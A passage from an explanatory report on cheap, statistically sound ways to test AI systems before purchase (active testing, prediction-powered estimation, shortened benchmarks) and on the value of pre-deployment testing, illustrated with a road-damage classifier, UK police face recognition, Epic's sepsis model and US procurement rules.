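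On MMLU-Redux, a set of academic questions, the method needed 144 labels to match the precision of 200 random ones. Across four benchmarks, it reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 28%, with an average of 22.9%. In a separate comparison on MMLU-Redux, allocating labels using the true standard deviations, which no evaluator would have in practice, did hardly better. The limiting factor there was how well the groups separated easy questions from hard ones.

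A poor surrogate makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because the evaluator samples at random within each group and knows each group's size. The method needs a surrogate much cheaper than the system under test, and answers that can be marked right or wrong. The money saved depends on the price of a label. Fifty-six fewer labels save the road agency $112, while cutting 1,225 radiologist's labels by 22.9% would save about CAD 4,600.

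### Active testing

Active testing goes further and chooses individual items. The surrogate predicts which items the system is likely to get wrong, and the evaluator picks those more often. This biases the result unless the evaluator corrects for it. Suppose a classifier gets eight easy photographs right and two hard ones wrong, so its error rate is 20%. An evaluator who draws a hard photograph half the time will find an error half the time.

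The remedy is to weight each result by its chance of selection under random sampling divided by its actual chance. Each hard photograph had a 25% chance of selection instead of 10%, so its weight is 0.4. Each easy one had a 6.25% chance, so its weight is 1.6. The expected error is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.6 × 0 = 0.2, the correct figure.

When the evaluator draws M items from a pool of N without putting any back, the estimate becomes

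(1/M) Σₘ vₘ ℓₘ, with vₘ = 1 + ((N − M)/(N − m)) × (1/((N − m + 1) qₘ) − 1).

Here ℓₘ is the loss on the m-th item (for example, 1 for an error and 0 for a right answer), and qₘ is the evaluator's probability of choosing that item from those remaining. Under random sampling, qₘ is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1.

In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation enough to make the method practical for large models. They gave the surrogate a few labelled examples at the start and never retrained it. On four text-classification tasks, active testing reduced the estimation error by an average of 32% compared with random sampling. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked even for a model ten times its size. However, they estimated a loss that penalises confident mistakes more heavily, while a tender would normally specify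 accuracy.

Wrong labels caused active testing to fail in one of the settings that Berrada and colleagues tested. An item that the surrogate predicts will be easy has a low chance of selection and therefore a large weight, so a wrong label on it can badly distort the estimate. They inspected the 45 items with the highest loss and found that 75% had wrong labels. Removing the items with the highest losses solved the problem. A road agency that uses active testing should therefore spend some of its savings on a second engineer to check the labels.

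Later studies are less favourable. Liu and colleagues found that reweighted active testing did no better than random sampling on questions that require a generated answer, because the weights magnify any mismatch between the surrogate and the system under test. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) found that it did worse than random sampling on two datasets for image classification, which is also the road agency's task.

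A buyer could easily miss such a failure, because it runs the test once and doesn't know the true accuracy. Even repeated runs can mislead. In *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators*, Zhu, Wu and Xu (2026) used active testing on a text classifier whose true accuracy was 69.5%. With 60 to 100 labels, the estimates were too high on average. The usual summary, root mean squared error, hardly changed, because the estimates became less scattered as the bias grew. Zhu and colleagues recommend setting a tolerance and testing whether the average of many repeated estimates falls within it. The agency could run this check on photographs it has already labelled in full before it relies on active testing for new ones.

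### Correcting cheap labels

An agency could also have an AI model label every photograph and use engineers to correct the result. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns against treating the output of AI judges as the truth, since their errors are systematic and bias the evaluation. Prediction-powered estimation measures that bias on a small sample and removes it. Let gᵢ be 1 if the classifier is right according to the AI label and yᵢ be 1 if it is right according to an engineer. With N photographs in all and n labelled by engineers, the estimated accuracy is

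(1/N) Σ gᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − gᵢ).

The first sum covers all the photographs and the second only those that engineers labelled. In a hypothetical example, A is right on 91.8% of 10,000 photographs according to the AI labels. Engineers label a random 500 and disagree with the AI on 30. The AI labels wrongly counted A as right on 21 of these and as wrong on the other nine. The correction is (9 − 21)/500 = −2.4 points, so the estimate is 89.4%.

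The corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 2.1 points, compared with 2.7 from the engineers' 500 labels alone. The gain depends on how often the AI and the engineers disagree. If they disagree more than about 9.5% of the time in this example, the corrected estimate is less precise than the engineers' labels alone. This limit is lower when the bidder's classifier is more accurate, so testing a strong product this way requires a very good AI labeller.

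Ashouritaklimi and colleagues combine this correction with active testing. Their estimator is

(1/M) Σₘ vₘ (ℓₘ − λ(g̃ₘ − ḡ)),

where g̃ₘ is now the loss according to the cheap label, ḡ its average over the whole pool, and λ the strength of the correction. For any fixed λ the estimate is unbiased. A λ of 1 reduces the variance if the actual and cheap estimates have a correlation above about 0.5, and a λ of 0.5 does so above about 0.25. These limits assume that both estimates vary on a similar scale. With a worse proxy, the correction adds noise.

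With budgets of up to 500 labels, the combined method generally beat both random sampling and ordinary active testing on four tables of numerical data and two image collections. The exception was one image collection, where full correction only matched random sampling. The combined method's confidence intervals also reached their stated coverage with fewer labels than the alternatives. A buyer with a contractual threshold needs such intervals. Berrada and colleagues' nominal 95% intervals for the estimation error contained the true value 88% of the time.

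### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods use no new labels. One reweights old results to match the new conditions. Suppose A is right on 96% of dry photographs and 86% of wet ones. In summer, when 90% of photographs are dry, its accuracy is 95%. If half of November's photographs are wet, reweighting predicts 91%. As *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, such methods commonly assume that the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and label does not. If wet leaves cover the cracks in November, A may do much worse on wet roads than it did in summer, and the prediction will be too high.

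Collecting more unlabelled photographs cannot fix this. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that, without some assumption linking the old and new data, unlabelled inputs cannot show how inputs relate to labels.

Other methods rely on the classifier's confidence. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve such scores. On tumour slides from an unfamiliar hospital, ranking 45 models by average confidence gave a correlation of only 0.19 with their true ranking. On heavily noisy photographs, the correlation was 0.05. Classifiers can stay confident as they start making mistakes. Checking whether several models agree doesn't necessarily help either, since *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that agreement can increase even when predictions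 are consistently wrong.

The best of the twelve, the nuclear norm, is high when a classifier is confident and spreads its answers across the classes. Its correlations were 0.77 on the slides and 0.94 on the noisy photographs. But it became unreliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one. If 10% of road photographs show damage, the ratio is 0.11. Average confidence worked well under such imbalance but failed on data from the new hospital, so the agency cannot rely on either. The imbalance test used many classes rather than two, so the problem may be milder or worse for road damage.

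*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) addresses the imbalance by adjusting confidence separately for each class, and reports accurate estimates under a range of shifts. The agency could use such a tool to decide which photographs to label next or to notice a problem after deployment, but an estimate made without labels is a weak basis for rejecting a bid.

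### How far benchmarks can shrink

Published savings are largest for ordinary language benchmarks, where each item is a single question. Perlitz and colleagues' 100- to 200-fold reduction applies when the aim is to preserve a ranking. Hugging Face describes researchers who cut a test from 14,000 questions to 100 and still estimated scores to within about 2%.

For agents, Hugging Face puts the reduction at only 2 to 3.5 times, a figure from Franck Ndzomga's *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*. Ndzomga kept only tasks that 30 to 70% of earlier agents had passed, because tasks that all agents pass or all agents fail don't help rank them. The filter removed 44 to 70% of the tasks and preserved the rankings well. Agent benchmarks have less to remove because they often start with only tens or hundreds of tasks, and each remaining task still requires a full run.

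Ndzomga's method needs full results from at least five to ten agents, and about fifteen for stable comparisons, before it can reduce testing. A buyer with its own unpublished tasks has no such results. Even if it paid to collect them, pass rates measured without perturbations could lead it to drop the wrong tasks. Tasks that nearly every agent completes under normal conditions would fall outside the band, but agents may fail some of them when a tool breaks, and those are the most important tasks to include in a robustness test.

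Running fewer tests preserved agents' rankings much better than their scores. When Ndzomga predicted results for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold, which a bidder's product would normally have, the best methods still ordered about 90% of agent pairs correctly. But they explained only 65% of the variation in scores, compared with 90% in an easier test.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from its other results, so some benchmarks don't have to be run. For 35 of 49 benchmarks, the median error was below 15% of the true score. A 15% error could turn a true score of 85% into a prediction of about 72% or 98%.

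### Rankings, thresholds and equal treatment

A shortened test that keeps only medium-difficulty tasks can rank bidders correctly without showing whether any of them meets a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 85% on a 100-task test, and two agents pass 80% and 60% of its 30 medium-difficulty tasks. If both agents pass 60 of the other 70 tasks and fail 10, they score 84% and 78% overall, and neither meets the threshold. If both pass all 70, they score 94% and 88%, and both meet it, although their scores on the shortened test are the same as before.

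The road agency needs far fewer labels if it only wants to know which classifier is better. When two yes-or-no classifiers give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so only the photographs on which they disagree affect the gap in accuracy and need labels. At blur severity 2, A and B disagree on an assumed 8% of photographs, so 98 labels measure B's 2-point lead as precisely as 1,225 would. But these labels would not show whether either classifier meets the 85% accuracy threshold. For that, the agency also needs labels on photographs where the classifiers agree, and enough of them for the whole confidence interval to lie above the threshold.

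Labelling only the photographs on which the two classifiers disagree treats both bidders alike, because each classifier affects the selection in the same way. Most adaptive methods don't treat bidders alike. Neyman allocation, for example, gives blurred photographs 44% of the labels to measure A but 35% to measure B. If the agency used A's allocation for both, its estimate for B would be slightly less precise than one from a random sample of the same size. If it used separate allocations, it would test the classifiers on different photographs and lose some of the precision of a paired comparison. A shared sample with 40% blurred photographs would be at least as precise as random sampling for both.

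Bisection raises a similar problem, since A's search ends at severity 2 and B's at severity 4. A losing bidder could fairly ask why it faced different tests. The agency can defend the difference more easily if it fixed the search rule, the sample sizes and the random seed before it opened the bids. It can also test every finalist at every severity the search reaches for any of them.

Scoring bidders against each other creates another problem, because a losing bid could decide the winner. HELM ranked models by how often they beat the others, and Perlitz and colleagues found that its top two models swapped places when they removed a weaker third model. In a tender scored this way, a supplier might gain by arranging for a slightly worse version of its own product to compete too. Scoring each bidder on its own accuracy avoids this.

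## When catching a failure before deployment repays the test

A test pays for itself if the loss it is expected to prevent exceeds the cost of the test and its false alarms. On the road agency's assumed figures, the artificial tests are worth about $56,000, while adding photographs from every field condition loses about $19,500. Real cases from hospitals and the police show that even a good test may save little if it is run late or nobody acts on the results.

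### The decision rule

Suppose the road agency is about to award the contract to bidder A and is deciding whether to test A's classifier first. Let p be the chance that the classifier has a serious weakness, such as missing so much damage in blurred photographs that the agency would have to replace it. If the agency deploys a weak classifier, it loses L. If it finds the weakness before the award, it pays only R, the cost of the remedy, which might be the higher price of bidder B's product.

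The test costs C. It finds a real weakness with probability d and raises a false alarm on a sound classifier with probability f. A false alarm costs G because the agency then rejects or delays a good product.

Without the test, the agency's expected loss is p·L. With the test, it is

p·d·R + p·(1 − d)·L + (1 − p)·f·G + C.

The four terms are the cost of fixing weaknesses that the test finds, the loss from those it misses, the cost of false alarms and the price of the test. Subtracting this total from p·L gives the value of the test:

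p·d·(L − R) − f·(1 − p)·G − C.

The rule works with averages, so it treats a 10% chance of losing $2 million the same as a certain loss of $200,000. A small agency that could not absorb a $2 million loss might reasonably pay more for a test than the rule suggests.

### The road agency's figures

Suppose p is 10%, L is $2 million, R is $200,000, f is 5% and G is $300,000. All of these figures are assumptions, and so are the detection rates. If the artificial tests find a serious weakness 40% of the time and cost $2,450 in labels, their value is

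0.1 × 0.4 × $1,800,000 − 0.05 × 0.9 × $300,000 − $2,450 = $72,000 − $13,500 − $2,450 = $56,050.

The false alarms cost more than five times as much as the labels.

Labeling photographs from 30 more field conditions would cost another $73,500. If they raise the detection rate from 40% to 70% without causing more false alarms, the extra detections are worth 0.1 × 0.3 × $1,800,000 = $54,000, so adding the field data loses $19,500. The artificial and field tests together are still worth $36,550, and an agency that looked only at this total could miss that the field data had reduced it. On these assumptions, the field data pay for themselves only if L exceeds $2.65 million.

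The results change a great deal with p, as the table shows.

| Chance of a serious weakness (p) | Value of artificial tests | Value of adding field data |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$10,100 | −$68,100 |
| 5% | $19,300 | −$46,500 |
| 10% | $56,050 | −$19,500 |
| 20% | $129,550 | $34,500 |
| 30% | $203,050 | $88,500 |

The artificial tests break even when p is about 2.4%, and the extra field data when p is about 13.6%. If p is 1%, the artificial tests would lose money even if they were free, because nearly all their alarms would be false. An agency buying a classifier that has worked well for years in a neighbouring county may therefore have little reason to test it again. A new product, or one moving to a different climate, has a higher p.

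The false-alarm rate, f, needs as much attention as the price. The 5% rate applies to the whole test, not to each condition, and the artificial tests no longer repay their cost once f reaches about 26%. An agency that rejected a bidder for narrowly missing the threshold in any one of 31 conditions could easily have a false-alarm rate above 26%.

Checking alarms before acting on them reduces the cost of false alarms. On the assumed figures, the artificial tests raise an alarm 8.5% of the time, and slightly more than half of those alarms are false. The agency could check an alarm about blur by collecting photographs with real blur and paying $2,450 to have them labeled. If this check were always right, it would remove the $13,500 expected cost of false alarms for an average of about $210, and raise the value of the testing to about $69,300.

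The agency can also test fewer field conditions. Labels for five conditions cost $12,250, which is worth paying if testing them raises the detection rate by about 7 percentage points. Testing all 30 would have to raise it by 41 points, more than the 30 points assumed here. A few field tests, chosen using the artificial results, could therefore repay their cost even though the full set does not.

These figures include only labeling costs. If the agency had to wait half a year for November weather, at the $26,000 assumed earlier, L would have to exceed about $3.5 million before the full set of field data paid for itself. If the agency also had to send vans out for every extra condition at survey prices, the field data would be far harder to justify.

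For an AI agent, the price of the runs can determine whether a test pays for itself. If a $124,000 test of one agent finds 70% of serious weaknesses and the other assumptions stay the same, the net loss is $11,500. If bisection cut the price to $76,000 and the test found weaknesses just as often, the net gain would be $36,500.

A buyer seldom has good figures for p or d. It can look at how often similar products have failed elsewhere and try its test on products whose record in use it already knows. Without such evidence, the break-even values are more useful than a single answer, because the agency's managers may not know whether p is 8% or 12% but may be confident that it is above 2.4%.

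### When a result cannot change the decision

The rule assumes the agency will act on what it learns. If it would buy A's classifier whatever the test found, the benefit of catching a failure and the cost of false alarms are both zero, so the value of the test is −C. This can happen when only one supplier has bid, when the results arrive after the award, or when the tender gives the agency no grounds for rejecting a fragile product. The test might still help the agency train its staff or choose a cut-off, but only if it is willing to change its training or cut-off in response to the results.

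Partial willingness matters too. Let a be the chance that the agency acts on a bad result. The value becomes

a × [p·d·(L − R) − f·(1 − p)·G] − C.

The artificial tests cost so little that they break even when a is only about 4%. Adding the field tests raises the break-even a to about 68%. Before paying for an expensive test, the agency should therefore decide what it will do if A fails.

### Police face recognition in the UK

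British police have had to decide what to do with an unwelcome test result for their face-matching software. Officers search the Police National Database for faces that match a picture of a suspect, and the software returns a list of candidates from about 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests reports around 25,000 searches a month. The department upgraded the matching algorithm, made by Cognitec, in 2021 and commissioned an independent test in winter 2023.

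*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, reports on searches for 401 volunteers in a database of about 180,000 images. The database contained another photograph of the same person in 3,513 searches. It contained none in 3,914 searches, so any candidate above the match threshold in those searches was a false positive. The table gives some of the results.

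| Match threshold | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct person found (%) | 91.9 | 97.4 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| Searches with a false positive, everyone (%) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 13.1 |
| Searches with a false positive, white people (%) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.04 | 2.4 |
| Searches with a false positive, Black women (%) | 0.0 | 1.2 | 9.9 | 38.5 |

The estimate of 9.9% comes from only 60 Black women and has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, but even the low end of that range is far above the rate for white people. The Home Office says the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the police's operational setting. In the laboratory's results, the algorithm reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the large differences between groups appear.

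Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about the loss of leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

That reversal may have been rational. A higher threshold also loses correct matches, and in the laboratory's test the system found Black people less often than white people at 0.9 (86.9% against 91.3%). But the police could not use the test to work out how many of their lost leads were genuine, because the evaluators required every photograph to be in focus, whereas police often search with stills from security cameras. The laboratory notes that match scores can change with image quality, so the threshold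 may need adjusting. A robustness curve for blurred faces at each threshold would have helped the police weigh correct matches lost against false matches avoided.

Blurred images are a problem in this system. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article on a November 2026 inspection report, says that inspectors found users uploading blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. The inspectors also reported continuing bias in the algorithm and found that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead that needed further enquiries.

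The findings reached other decision-makers slowly, which delayed any influence on their decisions. In *Police*, a written parliamentary answer, the policing minister, Jones (2026), said that the Home Office received draft results in March 2024 but that ministers first heard of the bias in October. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, the data protection regulator, said that it had learned of the problem only the previous week, about 20 months after the draft.

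The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia, and this time testing came earlier. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) explains that the department ran bidders' algorithms in its own test environment and used their performance as a selection criterion. The National Physical Laboratory then tested the winner before deployment and found settings that gave high accuracy and no significant differences between groups. Because testing came earlier, the department could have chosen another bidder, an option it did not have when it tested software already in use.

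Testing after deployment can still change what a buyer does. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that Essex police suspended their live facial recognition cameras after academics found that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black people than people from other ethnic groups.

### Losses outside the buyer's budget

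A false match harms the person whose photograph the software returns. According to police documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025. They add that nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports one man's account of his arrest for a burglary 100 miles away, although he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton that day. Neighbours saw police lead him away in handcuffs, and he could not work the next day. These harms do not appear in a police technology budget unless the force later pays compensation.

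The same gap can distort the road agency's calculation. Its $2 million loss figure might include only the cost of replacing the classifier, inspecting roads again and paying claims. Drivers often pay for damage to their cars themselves, and an injured cyclist may lose far more than any claim recovers. If those unrecovered losses add $1 million, L rises to $3 million. With the cost of photographs and labels unchanged, collecting the extra field data then produces a net gain of $10,500 instead of a net loss of $19,500.

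A public body has good reason to include these losses, since it buys the system on the public's behalf. It should also include the public's losses from false alarms. If rejecting a sound classifier leaves the agency with slower manual inspections for another year, drivers hit potholes that the classifier would have found, so G is larger than the agency's own expenses. Counting public harm only from missed failures would make almost any test look worthwhile.

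Because some harms are hard to price, the agency can instead calculate how large a loss would justify the test. On the original assumptions, the full field data would be justified if a failure caused $650,000 in losses beyond the agency's own $2 million. Managers may find it easier to judge whether harm to road users could plausibly reach $650,000 than to price each injury.

### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

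Epic Systems' sepsis model is a clearer case of a product that spread before independent tests had established how well it worked. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018 to warn staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

A common measure of such a model is the AUROC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, while pooled external studies covering 922,754 patients or visits gave 0.65.

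The practical consequences were worse than that figure suggests. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research on admitted patients in which the model, at standard alert settings, caught 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct. A hospital relying on it would have received roughly seven false alerts for every true one and no warning for two thirds of its sepsis patients.

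Part of the problem was that the first version of the model used antibiotics as a predictor, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a model that relies on them may reflect the doctor's suspicion instead of giving an early warning. Wong and colleagues also mention the choice of outcome labels and poor performance in new settings as possible causes.

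In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems and compared it with the first version on the same patients. They set each version's cut-off to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, range across health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
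| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version was better at every site, but most of its warnings were still false. These results also exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour, before a blood count was available, when Epic recommends ignoring the model's scores. They made up between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at each site. A buyer who wants to know how many patients the model will miss has to include them.

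The model's results at one hospital poorly predicted its results at another. The first version did fairly well in one of the four health systems and badly in another. For the second version, the cut-off that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have missed more cases than it expected. Wong and colleagues recommend that each institution validate the model locally.

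Local validation is likely to cost little compared with the loss it might prevent. Wong and colleagues used records of cultures, antibiotics and organ function to identify which patients had sepsis, so they did not have to pay a specialist to label each case. Their analysis took four weeks, although the data covered two to eighteen months at each site. A hospital can also run a model silently, without showing its scores to staff, as the four health systems did with the old model after they switched to the new one. Running a new model silently first would reveal its local false-alarm rate before anyone relied on it.

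The published tests did not change every buyer's decision. Epic reported that in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Some may have had good reasons to wait, such as the work of switching. None of the studies estimates how much harm or wasted staff time the first version caused, so L remains unknown. A missed alert does not always mean a missed diagnosis, because doctors and nurses look for sepsis themselves.

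### Does a late fix cost more?

People who sell or promote early testing often claim that a software defect costs 10 or 100 times as much to fix after release as during design. If that were generally true, the road agency could set L by multiplying R by such a factor. With a factor of 100, L would be $20 million, and collecting the extra field data would appear to produce a gain of $520,500 instead of a loss of $19,500.

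There is only weak evidence for a general law that delay makes issues harder to fix. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, which they believed was the largest study of the question at the time. They found that fixing an issue in a later phase did not consistently or substantially take more effort than fixing it soon after it arose, and concluded that finding issues sooner has no guaranteed return. A buyer therefore cannot assume that delay multiplies the effort of a fix by the same amount in every project, though it may still do harm in some.

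The study measured the effort of fixing a defect, which is only one part of L. In the example, L is ten times R, but the agency should not defend that ratio by citing a rule of thumb. If retraining the classifier costs $200,000 both before and after deployment, the other $1.8 million has to come from losses that the agency can list, such as emergency repairs to roads that the classifier passed as sound.

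A late remedy can cost more, even if the programming is no harder, because A no longer faces competition from B after the award. The artificial tests could still be worth running at the acceptance stage. On the assumed figures, they pay for themselves if the remedy costs less than about $1.6 million and the contract lets the agency insist on one.

### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

The US Defense Department, whose evaluators Brown and colleagues were advising, recently saved a lot of money on independent testing. Its Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of whether new weapons work under realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over weapons that failed, including the M16 rifle in Vietnam.

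In a memo of 27 May 2025, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilian positions and 15 military personnel, ended its contractor support, and projected savings of more than $300 million a year.

Reports differ on the size of the cut to the Pentagon testing office because they count different things. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* lists 126 civilian positions before the cut, 106 of them filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) lists 94 people, 82 of them civilians.

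| What the count includes | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian positions | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Filled civilian positions | 106 | 30 | 72% |
| Civilian staff in the 2025 news report | 82 | 30 | 63% |
| Civilian and military staff in the 2025 news report | 94 | 45 | 52% |

The difference between 106 and 82 civilians remains unexplained. The lower figure may leave out civilians on loan from the armed services, whom the memo sent back to their own departments. Staffing recovered to 45 positions by September 2025, according to a later Military Times article. That number equals the memo's combined civilian and military total, but the article compares it with civilian positions, so it may describe a partial recovery in civilian staff.

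The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded in *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Remaining staff told GAO auditors that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields where they lacked expertise. The end of a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

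The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, according to Military Times. Breaking Defense describes 173 as the number before the removal of 90 programmes, but GAO's summary refers to 173 programmes on the list in 2025, which fits the Military Times account better. Some removals did not reduce useful oversight, because the programmes had finished testing, merged or ended.

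The projected saving is hard to assess. Cutting 96 civilian positions would save $300 million only if each cost more than $3 million a year, so most of the money would have to come from elsewhere, such as contractor support. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), Democratic lawmakers asked who had produced the estimate and what analysis supported it. They wrote that, as of May 2026, the department had given no justification for the reorganisation.

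Even if the $300 million figure is correct, it covers only the savings, which average about $1.1 million a year for each of the 265 programmes on the earlier list. The cut saves money overall only if the losses that the lost testing would have prevented average less than that, and neither the memo nor GAO's findings include an estimate of those losses. GAO's findings concern weapons testing in general, not AI, and describe a higher risk of undetected problems without measuring how many failures the smaller office missed.

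Such failures are hard to count because an office that tests less also finds fewer of them. According to the lawmakers' letter, all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026. Terrill (2026) also reported their removal in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. This leaves outsiders with less evidence, since records of past test results are among the few sources a buyer could use to estimate how often products have serious weaknesses and how often independent tests find them.

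## What procurement rules and standards ask for now

The US government's memo on buying AI, the EU AI Act and Australia's technical standard all include requirements on testing or robustness, but the provisions described here do not require a full robustness curve. A draft international standard for neural networks comes closest, because it requires evaluators to set a limit in advance on how far performance may drop under a perturbation. Buyers can ask for more in their own tenders than these texts require.

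Procurement rules and standards differ in how specific they are. A general duty requires only that a system be robust or that somebody test it. A robustness measure sets a number for one condition, such as the largest acceptable fall in accuracy under noise. A curve sets such a number for every severity of that condition.

### US federal agencies

The main US rules are in the Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025), usually cited as M-25-22. It binds federal agencies and affects suppliers only through their contracts with those agencies. It covers solicitations issued from about the end of September 2025 and renewals of older contracts after that date. A county road agency could adopt its rules but would not have to.

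Agencies evaluating bids must test the proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable" to learn what the systems can and cannot do. During market research, they should also seek demonstrations in conditions close to real use. The memo specifies no perturbations, severities or thresholds, so an agency could plausibly comply by running each bidder's classifier on a few hundred clear photographs.

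The rules for testing after the award are more precise. The contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. In any independent evaluation, the agency must use data it has defined itself, which should be inaccessible to the supplier and as similar as possible to what the system receives in use. This is close to the hidden test set that Brown and colleagues recommend. The memo mentions it only among the terms for monitoring a signed contract, when bidder B has already lost, but does not prohibit agencies from using hidden data to compare bids as well.

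Realistic data include few examples of rare conditions. In the blurrier mix assumed for the road agency, 3% of photographs have the heaviest blur, so a representative sample of 1,225 would include only about 37 of them, and the margin of error on B's accuracy at that severity would be about 14 percentage points. The sample would give a good estimate of overall accuracy under present conditions, which is what the agency most needs. But it would be little help in predicting accuracy if rougher roads made heavy blur more common. With a curve, the agency could make that prediction by applying the new share of photographs at each severity to the accuracies it had already measured.

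An agency may instead let the supplier run the tests when that is most appropriate. It must then monitor the work closely and, if practicable, require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce them. For a blur test, that would mean at least the altered photographs (or the code and random seed that produced them), the cut-off and the classifier's output for each item. Unexplained overall scores, like those Kuehnert and colleagues found on suppliers' FactSheets, would not be enough.

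The memo also encourages agencies to require suppliers to meet performance standards before releasing a new version, and to return to the old version if the new one fails. This is a sensible precaution because retrained copies of a model can perform equally well on clear images but differently on degraded ones. However, it only works if the standards cover degraded images too.

The memo does not apply to the intelligence agencies or to AI in national security systems, so it misses some of the military uses that Brown and colleagues had in mind. It also excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as map navigation. To decide whether a product is exempt on these grounds, an agency considers whether it is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial functions other than AI. A word processor that corrects spelling would probably be exempt, unless the agency buys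 it mainly for its AI features.

AI that a contractor chooses on its own to use is also exempt. If a federal agency hired a firm to rate its roads and the firm decided to use a classifier, the memo's testing rules would not cover that classifier. The agency would only have to consider whether to make the firm disclose its use of AI.

According to Federal News Network, a follow-up memo of 11 December 2025 gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies so that the large language models they buy are truthful and politically neutral. The models must also acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Agencies must request documents such as the supplier's acceptable use policy, but should not require suppliers to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights.

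As reported, these requirements cover what a model answers but not how stable its answers are. The two are related, because a model might answer a carefully worded question truthfully but get it wrong when it contains typing errors. An agency could therefore test truthfulness on reworded questions and report the results for each kind of rewording. The limit on disclosure would not prevent this, because an average-case test needs only the model's answers. It could hinder a worst-case test, because the most thorough searches for harmful perturbations use the model's internals.

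Jose Arrieta, a former federal procurement and technology executive, told Federal News Network that agencies would need new contract templates to apply the December memo. He also asked how an agency could audit a model and give useful feedback without an explicit audit policy.

### The Pentagon's assessment framework

M-25-22 exempts national security systems, so the Defense Department needs other rules for much of what it buys. The US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), part of the annual defence act, requires the department to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The head of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which funds NRTK, leads the team responsible.

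The framework must include performance standards, documentation requirements, testing procedures, and methods and time periods for validating models. The team must also match the level of assessment to the risk of each use. Section 1533 doesn't mention robustness. The testing procedures could easily include a requirement for curves like the one Brown and colleagues proposed in 2021, but the team is free to leave it out.

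| Deadline | What the department must have done |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Named the organisations that will lead on particular uses of AI |
| 1 June 2027 | Completed the framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Assessed all major AI systems |

The department must brief Congress within 30 days of completing each step. The first deadline has passed, but the framework is not due for another six months, so suppliers cannot yet know what evidence they will need to provide. If the department takes until the deadline to finish the framework, it will have seven months to assess every major system. Artificial tests would fit into that period more easily than field tests that depend on the season.

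A system also counts as "major" only if it has at least 500 users in the department a year and is connected to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. An image classifier used by 200 specialists would not need the mandatory assessment, however harmful its mistakes.

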